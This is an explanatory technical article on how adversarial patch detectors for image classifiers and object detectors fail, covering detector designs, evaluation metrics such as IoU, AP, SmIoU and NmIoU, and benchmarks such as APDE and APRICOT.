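# How adversarial patch detectors fail: missed patches, false alarms and misplaced boxes

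## What is an adversarial patch detector, and in what ways can it be wrong?

An adversarial patch is a visible pattern, usually printed or pasted, that makes a computer vision model give a wrong output. The model under attack may be a classifier, which gives a whole image one label, or an object detector, which draws a labeled box around each object it finds. A patch detector is any method that reports whether an image contains such a patch and, usually, where. The protected model is the model that the patch attacks and the patch detector defends.

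Patches grew out of an older and less visible kind of attack. In the classic version, the attacker changes every pixel of an image by a tiny amount, too little for a person to notice, and searches for the combination of changes that pushes the model towards a wrong label. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, dropped the limit on how much a pixel may change and restricted the attack to one region instead. Inside that region the attacker may do anything. They chose the patch $p$ by solving

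$$\hat{p} = \arg\max_p \; \mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}\left[\log \Pr(\hat{y} \mid A(p, x, l, t))\right]$$

where $A$ pastes the patch onto an image $x$ at location $l$ after some transformation $t$, such as a rotation, and $\hat{y}$ is the label that the attacker wants. The averaging over many images, locations and transformations makes the patch portable. An attacker can make it once, print it, and put it into scenes whose lighting and contents they know nothing about. In the best-known demonstration, a classifier labelled a photograph of a tabletop "banana", and after the researchers laid a printed sticker beside the banana it answered "toaster".

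Patches serve two main purposes against object detectors, which Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *I Don't Know You, But I Can Catch You*, call hiding and appearing attacks. A hiding attack makes the protected model overlook a real object. Ji, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial YOLO*, show the standard case, in which YOLOv2, a fast object detector, draws no box around a person standing in plain view with a printed patch on their body. The patch is optimised to lower the score that YOLOv2 gives to the presence of an object, and two further terms in the optimisation keep the colours printable and the transitions between neighbouring pixels smooth.

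An appearing attack does the reverse and makes the protected model report something that is not there. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of patch defences, includes both kinds of attack. For the appearing attack, they optimised a patch to be detected as a "person" and pasted it at random spots in pictures with no people in them.

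Many patches look like coloured noise or garish abstract art. A naturalistic patch looks like an ordinary picture, often of a dog, because the attacker searches the images a generative model can produce for one that fools the protected model.

### From image to alarm

Most patch detectors follow the same steps. The detector scores each region of an image, where a region may be a candidate box, a small window or a single pixel. It keeps the regions whose scores pass a threshold. It turns these regions into either a box or a mask, which is a map of the image with a 1 for every pixel judged to belong to a patch and a 0 everywhere else. The system then either raises an alarm or removes the marked region and passes the altered image to the protected model.

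For example, *Segment and Complete* (SAC; Liu, Levine and colleagues, 2021) uses a segmentation network, which classifies pixels instead of whole images, to give every pixel a number between 0 and 1. Pixels above 0.5 form a rough mask. This mask may have holes, especially if the attacker has also tried to confuse the segmenter, so a completion step follows, which assumes that the patch is a square. For each side length $s$ on a list, the algorithm tries every possible square and counts the pixels on which the square and the rough mask disagree. If the count is at most a fraction $\gamma$ of $s^2$, the whole square goes into the final mask. When the real patch is a square of a size on the list and the rough mask is close enough to it, the final mask is certain to cover the whole patch. It may also cover a good deal of the area around the patch, since every other square that passes the test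 is included too. SAC then blacks out the masked pixels and runs the protected model on the resulting image.

The simpler response to a detected patch is to raise an alarm. DetectorGuard, which Liu and colleagues use as a contrast, issues an alert without locating or removing anything. Jing, Wang and colleagues (2024) object in *PAD* that this stops the system from working normally for as long as the attack lasts. Removing the patch keeps the system running, but also removes anything real inside the flagged region. The most common fill is black. NutNet, the detector that Lin and colleagues built, uses flat grey, and other methods repaint the region from the surrounding pixels or with an image generator.

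Detectors also differ in how they set the threshold. SAC uses 0.5 for every image, whereas PAD calculates a new threshold from the spread of scores in each image, because a threshold that suits a plain scene may be wrong for a busy one. *Saliuitl* (2025), a paper on recovering from patch attacks, lists reliance on fixed thresholds among the main shortcomings of existing defences.

### The cue behind each family

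Patch detectors differ mainly in what their score measures. *NAPGuard* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) divides them into methods that analyse the image for anomalies and methods that train a network to recognise patches. Sorting detectors by the cue they use gives a somewhat finer division.

Trained box detectors treat the patch as one more kind of object. Ji and colleagues built Ad-YOLO by adding a "patch" class to the last layer of YOLOv2 and training it on pictures with patches pasted in, so one network detects both people and patches in a single pass. NAPGuard also starts from an object detector but discards every class except "patch". Wu and colleagues train it to form similar internal features for an image and a sharpened copy, on the theory that the harmful part of a patch lies in its fine detail. When the detector is in use, they blur regions rich in natural content so that this fine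 detail stands out.

SAC is a trained segmenter, so it classifies pixels, whereas Ad-YOLO and NAPGuard classify boxes. Liu and colleagues first train the segmenter on attacked images with known patch masks, then attack the segmenter itself and train it further on the resulting patches. Both kinds of trained detector learn to recognize whatever their training patches have in common, rather than a cue someone specified in advance.

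*Local Gradients Smoothing* (Naseer, Khan and Porikli, 2018) describes a method, LGS, that measures the gradient at each pixel, or how sharply the values change from that pixel to the next, horizontally and vertically. LGS rescales the gradients to run from 0 to 1, divides the image into overlapping blocks of 15 by 15 pixels, and selects any block whose average gradient exceeds 0.1. In its original form, it reduces the sharp detail in those blocks rather than blacking them out.

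*Jedi* (Tarchoun, Ben Khalifa and colleagues, 2023) uses entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the pixel values in a window are, to locate patches. A window of uniform grey has an entropy of zero, a window split evenly among four shades has two bits, and a window of random noise has more. An autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and rebuilds it, then extends the high-entropy spots into a complete patch region.

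A patch has to disturb the protected model to work, and Zmask uses that disturbance to locate the patch. According to Zheng and colleagues, it computes z-scores (how many standard deviations a value lies from its usual level) on the network's internal features and masks the pixels that correspond to excessive activation.

Other detectors use generative models. A network that has learned to rebuild only ordinary images should rebuild a patch badly. NutNet splits the image into blocks, passes them through an autoencoder trained on clean content, and masks what the autoencoder fails to reproduce. DIFFender uses a diffusion model, an image generator steered by text, with two prompts to locate the patch and restore the picture underneath.

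PAD needs no examples of patches. It looks for regions that don't match their surroundings, which Jing and colleagues measure in two ways. The first is mutual information, or how much a small window reveals about the four windows next to it. This is high between neighbouring pieces of a brick wall and low between a patch and the coat it is stuck on. For the second, PAD recompresses the image at several quality settings and records how much each pixel changes, since a patch that comes from a different source than the rest of the image may respond differently. PAD merges the two measures into one map and compares it with outlines from the Segment Anything Model, a general-purpose segmenter. It treats any outlined region that overlaps the map enough as a patch.

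An adversarial patch is defined by its effect on the protected model, which none of these cues measures directly. Patches tend to have sharp edges, high entropy and a poor fit with their surroundings, but a real patch can lack these features, a cluttered scene can hide them, and a harmless object can have them all. Zmask comes closest to measuring the effect, though strong activation can occur without a wrong answer.

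### Three errors in one street scene

For example, a camera above a pedestrian crossing films a man with a hiding patch on his chest and a bright poster on the wall behind him. On its own, the protected model draws no box around the man. A patch detector that works as intended marks the patch but not the poster. The system blacks out the patch, and the protected model may then detect the man.

If the patch detector does not flag the square, that is a miss, or false negative, and the man stays hidden. If it flags the poster, that is a false alarm, or false positive. If it flags the real patch but the flagged area fits badly, that is mislocalisation. The area may cover only the lower half of the patch, which leaves the upper half in the picture, or it may spread over the man's head and legs, so that removal deletes the person it was supposed to reveal.

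The errors can also occur together. If the patch detector flags the poster and nothing else, it has missed the real patch and raised a false alarm. A system that only checks whether the image contains a patch would still log a correct alarm.

### Scores, thresholds and the usual measures

Each flag comes with a confidence score, which looks like a probability but isn't necessarily one. Ji and colleagues explain that in YOLOv2 the score stands for the expected overlap between the predicted box and a true one. A wrong prediction can also have a high score. In the demonstration by Brown and colleagues, the classifier mistook the tabletop for a toaster with 99% confidence.

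Suppose a small test set contains five real patches and a patch detector produces six flags. From most to least confident, the flags fall on a patch (0.95), a patch (0.90), a poster (0.80), a patch (0.70), a shop sign (0.55) and a patch (0.40). The detector never flags the fifth patch. Precision is the share of flags that are right, and recall is the share of real patches that the detector finds. Both depend on the confidence threshold.

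| Threshold | Correct flags | False alarms | Misses | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 2/2 = 1.00 | 2/5 = 0.40 |
| 0.60 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/5 = 0.60 |
| 0.30 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 4/6 = 0.67 | 4/5 = 0.80 |

With a lower threshold, the detector finds more patches, but in this example it also flags the poster and then the shop sign. The detector itself is the same in every row.

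Average precision, or AP, summarizes a detector's performance across all thresholds in one number. To compute it, we go down the list of flags and record the precision at each real patch: 1/1, 2/2, 3/4 and 4/6. The patch that the detector never finds counts as zero, so the average over all five patches is about 0.68. Evaluation software differs slightly in how it interpolates between these points.

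All of this assumes a rule for when a flag counts as correct. The usual rule is based on intersection over union (IoU), which is the area that the flag and the real patch share, divided by the total area they cover together.

- A flag over its lower six rows shares 60 pixels with it, and together they cover 100, so the IoU is 0.60.
- A flag of 15 by 20 pixels that contains the whole patch shares 100 pixels with it, and together they cover 300, so the IoU is 0.33.

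The same calculation works for masks of any shape when it is done by counting pixels. The result is the number of correctly marked pixels divided by the total number of correctly marked, wrongly marked and missed pixels. Zheng and colleagues use this version because some detectors produce ragged masks that don't fit a rectangle.

Under AP@0.5, a flag counts as correct only if its IoU is at least 0.5. The flag over six rows therefore counts as a success, although removing the flagged area would leave 40 pixels of the patch in the image. The larger flag counts as a false alarm and the patch beneath it as a miss, although removing the flagged area would erase the whole patch and 200 other pixels. A stricter variant, mAP@0.5:0.95, averages AP over several IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, so it penalises loose boxes more heavily.

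Papers on patch defences report AP for two different things. AP for patches measures how well the patch detector finds patches, as in the example. AP for the protected objects, often people, measures how well the protected model finds those objects after the defence is applied. Under a hiding attack, a higher AP for people means a better defence. Under an appearing attack, Zheng and colleagues take a high AP for "person" to mean that the attack has succeeded, because their test images contain no real people, only patches designed to be detected as people.

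## How are a detector's errors counted, and what do the usual scores hide?

Flags that just reach the IoU of 0.5 required under AP@0.5 can leave an image in very different states.

Take a patch of 60 by 60 pixels, 3,600 in all, and suppose that the system blacks out whatever the detector flags.

- A box of the right size sits 20 pixels too far to one side. Box and patch share 2,400 pixels and together cover 4,800, so the IoU is 0.5. A third of the patch stays in the picture.
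- A box of 60 by 120 pixels contains the whole patch. They share 3,600 pixels and together cover 7,200, so the IoU is again 0.5. Removal deletes the entire patch and an equal area of the scene.

A box that covers exactly half of the patch and nothing else also has an IoU of 0.5. Removing the pixels inside it leaves the rest of the scene intact, but 1,800 pixels of the patch remain.

IoU merges two quantities that matter separately for removal. Let $c$ be the share of the patch that the flag covers, and $q$ the share of the flag that really is patch. Then

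$$\frac{1}{\text{IoU}} = \frac{1}{c} + \frac{1}{q} - 1$$

The shifted box has $c = q = 2/3$, and the tall box has $c = 1$ and $q = 1/2$. If the system only raises an alarm, either box is enough. Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2019) argue for this reason in *APRICOT*, a collection of photographs of printed patches, that finding part of a patch should be enough to alert a system.

The same error in pixels also lowers IoU more for a small patch. If a flag extends 5 pixels too far on every side of the 60-pixel patch, the IoU is 3,600/4,900, or 0.73. The same margin around a 20-pixel patch gives 400/900, or 0.44, which fails the usual test. An error of 5 pixels is ordinary. *Boundary IoU* (2021), an analysis of segmentation scores, cites an older finding that two people outlining the same object seldom differ by more than 1% of the image's diagonal, whatever the object's size. In an image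 of 416 by 416 pixels, 1% of the diagonal is nearly 6 pixels.

### The APDE benchmark and its two mask scores

*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* compares 11 defences on one dataset, called APDE (Adversarial Patch Defense Evaluation). Nine of the defences are patch detectors of the kinds described above. The other two are certified defences, which are proven robust, but only under strict assumptions about the number and size of the patches.

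The patches were made with 13 attack methods against 11 protected models. Eight of the methods produced one patch against each model, for a total of 88, and the other five produced six more between them. Zheng and colleagues applied each of the 94 patches to 1,000 images from two standard collections, INRIA-Person and COCO, which gave 94,000 images. In the hiding attacks, every labelled person wears a patch. The software that pastes each patch records its exact position, so nobody had to draw the true masks by hand. The attacker had full access to the model under attack, so the results are close to a worst case for the protected model.

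For each image $n$, let $TP_n$ be the number of patch pixels that the detector marks, $FP_n$ the number of other pixels that it marks, and $FN_n$ the number of patch pixels that it leaves unmarked. Zheng and colleagues compute two scores from these counts:

$$\text{SmIoU} = \frac{\sum_{n} TP_n}{\sum_{n} (TP_n + FP_n + FN_n)}$$

$$\text{NmIoU} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{TP_n}{TP_n + FP_n + FN_n}$$

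SmIoU computes a single IoU over the pooled pixels of all $N$ images. NmIoU computes the IoU of each image and averages the results, so an image with a small patch counts as much as one with a large patch.

The same choice exists throughout image segmentation. In *Revisiting Evaluation Metrics for Semantic Segmentation*, Wang, Berman and colleagues (2023) trace the pooled score to a 2008 competition and criticise it for favouring large objects, which contribute most of the pixels. They trained 15 networks on 12 datasets and found that pooled scores were usually higher than per-image averages. For one common network on street scenes, the pooled score was 80.9 out of 100 and the per-image average was 70.2.

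### Does the gap between the scores reveal flagged background?

In APDE, SmIoU, the pooled score, is higher than NmIoU for SAC, Ad-YOLO, NAPGuard and NutNet, and lower for the other patch detectors. Zheng and colleagues looked at individual masks to find out why. SAC tends to draw small masks that stay within the patch, and it does better on large patches, which raises SmIoU. PAD often marks large areas of background as patch, which lowers SmIoU. Zheng and colleagues conclude that comparing the two scores shows whether a defence tends to mistake background for patch.

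Small invented examples are enough to test this. Each row of the table gives a detector's results on two images as counts of $(TP, FP, FN)$.

| | First image | Second image | SmIoU | NmIoU | Background as share of flagged area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (9000, 500, 500) | (100, 900, 0) | 0.83 | 0.50 | 13% |
| B | (1000, 100, 0) | (500, 20000, 0) | 0.07 | 0.47 | 93% |
| C | (5000, 0, 5000) | (1000, 0, 0) | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0% |
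| D | (1000, 9000, 0) | (100, 900, 0) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 90% |

Detector B fits the claim, since it marks a vast area of background in one image and its SmIoU is far below its NmIoU. Detector A's SmIoU is far above its NmIoU, although nine tenths of what it marks in the second image is background. Detector C marks no background pixels, but its SmIoU is still lower than its NmIoU because it misses half of a large patch. Nearly everything detector D marks is background, yet its two scores are equal.

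A little algebra shows why. Write $U_n = TP_n + FP_n + FN_n$ for the area that the flag and the patch cover together in image $n$. SmIoU is then also an average of the per-image IoUs, but one in which each image has a weight proportional to $U_n$. It follows that

$$\text{SmIoU} - \text{NmIoU} = \frac{\text{Cov}(U, \text{IoU})}{\bar{U}}$$

where $\bar{U}$ is the mean of $U_n$ and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when images with a large $U$ tend to have a high IoU. The sign of the gap therefore depends on which images carry the false area. Background flagged in images with small patches can leave the gap positive, and background flagged in a few enormous regions can make it negative. Even a detector that never marks any background can have a gap in either direction, depending on whether it covers large patches or small ones more completely.

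NutNet is a counterexample in the benchmark's own results. It is among the four detectors with the higher SmIoU, yet Zheng and colleagues write in the supplement that NutNet and LGS tend to misidentify background as patch. Their account of PAD may well be right, but the evidence for it comes from the masks, and the gap adds little. Reporting $q$, the share of the flagged area that is really patch, would be simpler and would use the same pixel counts.

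They also report that defences locate larger patches better but protect people from them less well. Some of the improvement in location may come from how IoU is calculated, since an error of a few pixels along the edge lowers it less for a large patch than for a small one.

### Locating patches and protecting people

NAPGuard located patches far better than any other detector in APDE on both mask scores. NutNet was only average at locating them, but attacks succeeded least often when NutNet was the defence. Zheng and colleagues take this as evidence that accurate patch detection does not guarantee good protection.

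The difference in protection is narrower than this contrast suggests. Under hiding attacks, the AP for people averaged 30.74 without a defence, 76.53 with NutNet, 76.12 with PAD and 75.94 with NAPGuard. NAPGuard's large lead in locating patches therefore did not give it better protection on average. It did better than NutNet on five of the 11 protected models, including four of the five versions of YOLO. NutNet's advantage is clearer in the worst cases. Its lowest AP for people against any attack on any model was 55.79, compared with 46.93 for NAPGuard and 40.99 for PAD.

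Whether better patch location comes with better protection also depends on the attack. T-SEA makes patches that don't resemble ordinary pictures. Against these, NAPGuard had both a higher SmIoU than NutNet, 77 to 18 out of 100, and a higher AP for people, 79 to 68. DM-NAP uses a diffusion model to make a patch that looks like a Pomeranian dog. Against this patch, NAPGuard again had the higher SmIoU, 35 to 13, but NutNet had the higher AP for people, 81 to 74.

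With NutNet, the AP for people under T-SEA rose from 37 to 68, even though the SmIoU was only 18. This is probably in part because removing some of a patch may be enough to spoil its pattern, and because a mask that spills over onto empty pavement lowers the IoU without hiding anybody.

Zheng and colleagues recommend judging defences by the AP of the attacked object, because it agrees closely with defence performance. Some of that agreement is built in, since they measure defence performance by the attack success rate, which, like AP, depends on what the protected model detects after the defence has run. Person AP can also be high when a defence misses the patches. SAC found almost none of the patches made by GNAP, another method that produces pictures of dogs, and its SmIoU was 0.07 out of 100. The person AP was still 73, almost exactly what it was with no defence, because the patches did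 fairly little damage to begin with. Against T-SEA, SAC located patches much better and raised the AP by 12 points, but only to 49. Someone who compared only the final APs would wrongly conclude that SAC works better against GNAP.

### APRICOT and how seldom its patches work

Weak patches are common in photographs of real scenes. APRICOT contains 1,011 photographs of 60 printed patches, which Braunegg and colleagues made for appearing attacks. They designed each patch to make an object detector report one of ten kinds of object, such as an apple, a suitcase or a person. They made a round and a square patch for each kind of object and each of three models (Faster R-CNN, SSD and RetinaNet). In the summer of 2019, 20 volunteers photographed the patches with their phones in public places, indoors and outdoors, from distances and angles they chose. Every photograph contains exactly one patch,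 which typically fills about 2% of the image.

Braunegg and colleagues counted a patch as having fooled a model if the model produced a detection with confidence above 0.30 whose box overlapped the patch with an IoU of at least 0.10. They set the IoU threshold low because a patch often sets off a cluster of small false detections. They ignored boxes more than twice the size of the patch, since these might belong to a real object, such as the bench the patch was lying on. They also tested the patches digitally by pasting them into ordinary images.

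| Protected model | Pasted, any class | Pasted, intended class | Photographed, any class | Photographed, intended class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 77% | 24% | 38% | 11% |
| RetinaNet | 76% | 27% | 31% | 4% |
| SSD | 65% | 9% | 17% | 2% |

The patches fooled Faster R-CNN in 38% of the photographs and made it report the intended object in 11%. These figures include patches made for the other two models. Patches made for Faster R-CNN itself made it report the intended object in 17% of their photographs.

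The 38% may overstate the effect of the attack. Models often labelled the square patches as kites, televisions or books, and the round ones as kites, umbrellas or frisbees. Braunegg and colleagues suspect that bright colours explain the kites. A harmless card with equally bright colours might have received some of the same labels, but they report no photographs of such cards for comparison. The stricter figure of 11% is better evidence of the attack's effect.

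Patch size accounts for part of the drop between pasted and photographed patches. The pasted patches filled 5% to 25% of the image, whereas the patch filled less than 10% in 947 of the 1,011 photographs. The few larger photographed patches worked far more often. When Braunegg and colleagues tested Faster R-CNN on the patches made for it, it detected the intended object in all nine photographs in which the patch filled 10% to 20% of the image. Nine photographs are too few to establish a rate, but the pasted patches also worked more often when they were larger.

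Braunegg and colleagues noticed that patches which worked well digitally also tended to work better in print, and inferred that an attacker could develop a patch on a computer with some confidence. But in experiments with *REAP* (2023), a benchmark that renders patches onto more than 14,000 traffic signs with realistic perspective and lighting, success in simpler digital simulations did not predict success under realistic conditions, and patches seemed a smaller threat than earlier work had suggested.

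Defences are hard to compare when the fooling rate is already low. Liu and colleagues tested SAC on APRICOT's development set, which has 138 photographs of six patches. SAC reduced the number of photographs in which Faster R-CNN reported the attacker's intended object from 11 (7.97%) to three (2.17%). The model wasn't fooled in the other 127 even without a defence, so a patch detector that never flagged anything would have been counted as protecting it in those. Jing and colleagues report 2.27% for PAD on the same set and point out that SAC, which had trained on APRICOT's patches, did only 0.1 points better. One photograph changes the rate by 0.7 points, so this difference is too small to show which detector is better.

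### Counting harmless misses apart

Suppose that 38 out of 100 patches fool the protected model, as with Faster R-CNN on APRICOT, and that a patch detector finds 80 of the 100, giving it a recall of 0.80. If the 20 it misses are all among the 62 harmless patches, it catches every successful attack, but if they are all among the 38 harmful ones, it misses more than half of the successful attacks. Measuring how well the detector protects the model therefore requires its recall on the harmful patches alone, since its overall recall is the same in both cases.

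Some detectors miss one kind of attack, effective or ineffective, much more often than the other. *SpaNN* (Byrd Victorica, Dán and Sandberg, 2025) presents a detector that follows how clusters of strong activation in the protected model change as a threshold rises, and scores it separately on the two kinds. In object detection, the paper counts an attack as effective if at least one object that the model found in the clean image no longer has a detection overlapping it by more than 50%. In classification, an attack is effective if the model gives a wrong label.

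SpaNN was compared with several other methods, including a version of Jedi that raises an alarm only if masking the suspicious region changes the model's output. This version usually misses patches that have no effect on the output. On single patches in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs for classification, it judged 89% of images correctly when the attacks were effective and 50% when they were not. NAPGuard, which uses only the image, scored 70% and 69%, so which of the two ranks higher depends on whether the attacks were effective.

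*Fight Fire with Fire* (2023) also describes misses that depend on the strength of the patch. One of its techniques inserts an object, called a canary, into the image and raises an alarm if the protected model fails to detect it. The technique misses some adversarial patches because they are too weak to disturb the canary. But such a patch could still be strong enough to hide the person wearing it, so these misses aren't necessarily harmless.

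Missing a patch matters even when the patch does no harm. Byrd Victorica and colleagues argue that noticing failed attempts lets an operator learn of an attack before it succeeds. Whether a patch is harmless also depends on the model and the view. The same APRICOT photographs fooled Faster R-CNN more than twice as often as SSD, and a patch that fails from across the street may work when the camera comes closer. Harmless misses therefore belong in a separate column of the results.

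### Test sets without clean images

Every image in the APRICOT and APDE datasets contains a patch, so a detector that raised an alarm on every image would catch every attack in both. Neither dataset can be used to calculate the false-alarm rate, which is the share of clean images that set off an alarm. Precision and mask scores do count background wrongly flagged in an image that contains a patch, but they don't measure how often the detector would raise an alarm when there is no attack.

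Adding clean images to SmIoU or NmIoU does not solve the problem. When an image has no patch and the detector flags nothing, the IoU is 0/0. In the pooled score, that image adds nothing to either sum, so the detector gets no credit for correctly flagging nothing. Wang and colleagues discuss a convention for per-image scores in which a clean image scores 1 if the detector marks nothing and 0 if it marks anything. Under this rule, marking one stray pixel gets the same score as blacking out a whole street.

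Zheng and colleagues ran their defences on clean images and measured the AP for people. It was 92.70 with no defence, 92.70 with SAC, 92.68 with NAPGuard, 91.41 with PAD and 89.41 with NutNet. These scores show how much the defences interfere with finding people, but they don't measure false alarms, since a detector could black out a shop sign in every image without changing the AP for people.

With other test sets, researchers can count false alarms directly. *Fight Fire with Fire* used 1,960 photographs of a person holding a printed patch and 1,960 without a patch, taken in 14 situations, and traced one of its false alarms to a complex background. *AutoDetect* (2025), which looks for patches that an attacker has planted in a model's training data, includes every test image twice, once clean and once with a patch of 25 by 25 pixels. Its main score is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly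 chosen patched image scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. The AUROC does not depend on the mix of clean and patched images, but it doesn't show how many false alarms a system will raise at the threshold it uses. In real use, far fewer than half of the images will contain a patch.

Showing each scene twice also means that the patch is the only difference between the two versions. For APRICOT, Braunegg and colleagues suggest adding clean images from COCO, so that about 2.5% of the combined set contains a patch. That mix is more realistic than an even split, but the clean and patched images then come from different sources. A method that gives one score to a whole image could partly separate them by camera or resolution, without having learned anything about patches.

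## Why do detectors miss patches in cluttered scenes?

Most patch detectors look for a region that stands out from its surroundings. A patch with sharp edges and unpredictable pixels stands out on a bare wall, but less so in a street market, where awnings, crates and faces have them too. A detector may give the patch the same score in both scenes but miss it in the market because so much else in the image scores nearly as high.

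### The same patch on a wall and in a market

A detector might measure the entropy of small windows and flag any window whose entropy is more than three standard deviations above the scene's average. The numbers in this example are invented.

| | Plain wall | Market |
|---|---|---|
| Average entropy of the background | 3.0 bits | 5.0 bits |
| Standard deviation | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Threshold | 3.0 + 3 × 0.5 = 4.5 | 5.0 + 3 × 0.7 = 7.1 |
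| Patch at 6.0 bits | flagged | missed |

An operator could keep the threshold at 4.5 in the market, and the detector would then flag the patch. But if the market's entropy scores follow a bell curve, it would also flag about 76% of the background windows. Raising the threshold to just under 6.0, the highest that still catches the patch, would reduce this to about 8%, so no threshold on entropy alone can catch this patch without also flagging some of the background.

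In a slightly busier scene, with an average entropy of 5.6 bits and a standard deviation of 0.8, the threshold would be 8.0 bits. That is the maximum for a greyscale image with 256 shades, so the detector could never flag anything.

Small patches are harder to detect in clutter because the detector needs small windows to find them, and a window's entropy cannot exceed the base-2 logarithm of its number of pixels. A window of 50 by 50 pixels can reach the full 8 bits, but one of 8 by 8 pixels cannot exceed 6. In small windows, the entropies of patches and foliage are both close to this lower limit, so they differ less.

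### How Jedi sets its threshold

Jedi, the entropy-based detector, uses a formula that resembles the one in the example:

$$\text{thr} = \mu_{\text{clean}} + (w_{\text{tolerance}} + w_{\text{image}})\,\sigma_{\text{clean}}$$

Here $\mu_{\text{clean}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{clean}}$ are the mean and standard deviation of entropy in a set of known clean images from the intended dataset or application. Tarchoun and colleagues choose $w_{\text{tolerance}}$ by experiment, based on how much risk the user accepts. The current image affects the threshold only through the weight $w_{\text{image}}$, which depends on the image's entropy distribution.

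The wall and the market are therefore more like two installations of Jedi than two frames from one camera. If the weights add up to 3, calibrating Jedi on pictures of the wall would give a threshold of 4.5, and calibrating it on pictures of the market would give 7.1. If someone calibrated it on the wall and then pointed the camera at the market, $w_{\text{image}}$ would have to grow by 5.2 to raise the threshold to 7.1. With a smaller increase, Jedi would be more likely to catch the patch but would also flag more of the market.

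Tarchoun and colleagues compared the entropy of patches with that of random 50-by-50-pixel crops from two collections of ordinary photographs. The patches had at least 30% more entropy on average, but the ordinary crops varied enough that the two distributions overlapped slightly. They also tried fixed thresholds and concluded that a value that suits one outdoor image may not suit another.

As a second safeguard, Jedi deletes scattered spots from its entropy map before its autoencoder fills in the shape of the patch. High entropy in natural images mostly comes from edges, which leave such spots. Deleting them should work well for a window frame or a lamp post, but less well for a hedge or a crowd, where the high-entropy spots lie side by side, as they do in a patch.

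Jedi did worse in busier pictures. Tarchoun and colleagues tested it on CASIA, a set of indoor recordings made under controlled conditions, and on INRIA-Person, which they describe as an outdoor, high-entropy setting. On CASIA, a patch lowered the average precision (AP) for people from 91.47 to 39.60, and Jedi raised it to 88.21, recovering 94% of the loss. On INRIA-Person, a patch lowered the AP from 53.22 to 12.17, and Jedi raised it only to 28.03, recovering 39% of the loss.

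Clutter is a plausible reason for the gap, but the two datasets also differ in many other ways. Even without a patch, the protected model did far worse on INRIA-Person than on CASIA. The rate at which Jedi located patches with an IoU above 0.5 also fell, from 93.49% on CASIA to 38.80% on INRIA-Person, but the INRIA-Person test used naturalistic patches, so the patch changed along with the scene. The rate for LGS, which looks for steep gradients, rose from 57.25% to 73.11% on the same two tests, though it should have fallen too if clutter were the only cause.

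### Gradients, activations and mismatched surroundings

Clutter can make LGS miss patches as well as raise false alarms, because LGS rescales each image's gradients to run from 0 to 1 before it flags every block whose average exceeds 0.1. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that the strongest gradient in a picture is 150 and the patch averages 30. After rescaling, the patch scores 0.20 and LGS flags it. If the picture also had a chrome railing with an edge of 320 on its far side, the unchanged patch would score 0.09 and LGS would miss it.

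Detectors that look for strong activation inside the protected model can have the same trouble if they set the threshold relative to the strongest activation in the image. Byrd Victorica and colleagues studied such thresholds on 3,334 ImageNet photographs, each in a clean version and in versions with one, two and four patches. They counted the neurons whose activation exceeded a fraction $\beta$ of the highest activation, and the windows whose entropy exceeded the same fraction of the highest entropy. A detector that relies on one of these counts works only at values of $\beta$ where the count differs between clean and patched images. They also argue that the best threshold in existing detectors depends on the dataset, the protected model or the attack.

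The SpaNN detector repeats the count at many values of $\beta$ instead of one, and passes the number and spread of the clusters at each value to a small classifier. It therefore uses the arrangement of the strong responses as well as their strength. A patch tends to produce one dense group, so SpaNN has evidence of the patch even where the background also responds strongly.

PAD relies on a patch sharing little information with the windows next to it. In a market, a melon and the price tag beside it also share little information, so low mutual information is common even without a patch. PAD also sets its threshold from the scores in the current image, so it fits the wall-and-market example better than Jedi does, although its scores don't measure entropy.

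### Leaves that rebuild as badly as patches

NutNet masks the blocks that its autoencoder fails to reproduce. The autoencoder compresses each block into a short code, which can easily describe a piece of sky but not the exact positions of several hundred leaf edges. Training on clean photographs teaches the network what leaves and faces generally look like, which isn't enough to redraw the particular leaves in a scene or the faces in a distant crowd.

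Many attackers also make their patches smooth, because smooth patterns survive printing better. A patch made of broad blobs of colour may therefore be easier to reconstruct than the hedge behind it. If the reconstruction error is 0.02 for a wall, 0.07 for the patch and 0.09 for the hedge (invented figures), any threshold high enough to avoid flagging the hedge also misses the patch.

*DiffPAD* (Fu, Pashami and colleagues, 2025) shrinks the image, restores it to full resolution with a diffusion model, and then searches for the patch with a sliding window and a threshold that adapts to the image. Shrinking destroys fine detail, so the model has to fill in leaves and gravel as well as the patch. The adaptive threshold may keep leaves and gravel from being flagged, but it could also cause the detector to miss the patch.

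### When a patch fills part of one cell

Trained detectors such as Ad-YOLO and NAPGuard have no explicit entropy or gradient threshold, but they also miss small patches in cluttered scenes. The network reduces the image to a coarse grid of cells and describes each cell with a list of numbers. YOLOv2, on which Ad-YOLO is built, turns a 416 by 416 pixel image into a 13 by 13 grid, with each cell 32 pixels wide. A patch 96 pixels wide can fill nine cells, but one 16 pixels wide fills at most a quarter of one cell, and the description of that cell also depends on the rest of its contents and a wide area around it. A blank wall adds little to the description, but a rack of patterned scarves makes up most of it, so the network has to distinguish the patch from the scarves. Later versions of YOLO add finer grids with cells 8 pixels wide, which helps with small patches.

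Some detectors delete small patches after finding them. PAD cleans its map with an operation called opening, which removes any region too narrow to hold a small square. In the supplement by Jing and colleagues, the base size of the square is the shorter side of the image divided by 80, and the initial opening uses twice that size. The square is therefore about 10 pixels wide for a 416 by 416 image and 27 pixels wide for a 1,920 by 1,080 video frame. Opening is meant to remove isolated background specks, but it also removes any patch that leaves an equally small mark on the map.

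### Signal dilution

*Adversarial Patch EXterminator* (Wang, Ni et al., USENIX Security 2026) describes the general problem as signal dilution, in which the many background pixels drown out the few unusual ones when a detector computes its statistics over a whole image. The paper names three hard cases, which are tiny patches, patches with irregular outlines, and background-coherent patches, whose colour and texture resemble their surroundings.

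A tiny patch of 30 by 30 pixels makes up 0.09% of an image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, so it barely changes the average of any score. In a crop of 150 by 300 pixels around the person wearing it, the same patch makes up 2%. Cropping doesn't change the entropy of a window inside the patch, but it does change everything the detector computes from the whole picture, such as the mean, the maximum or the threshold.

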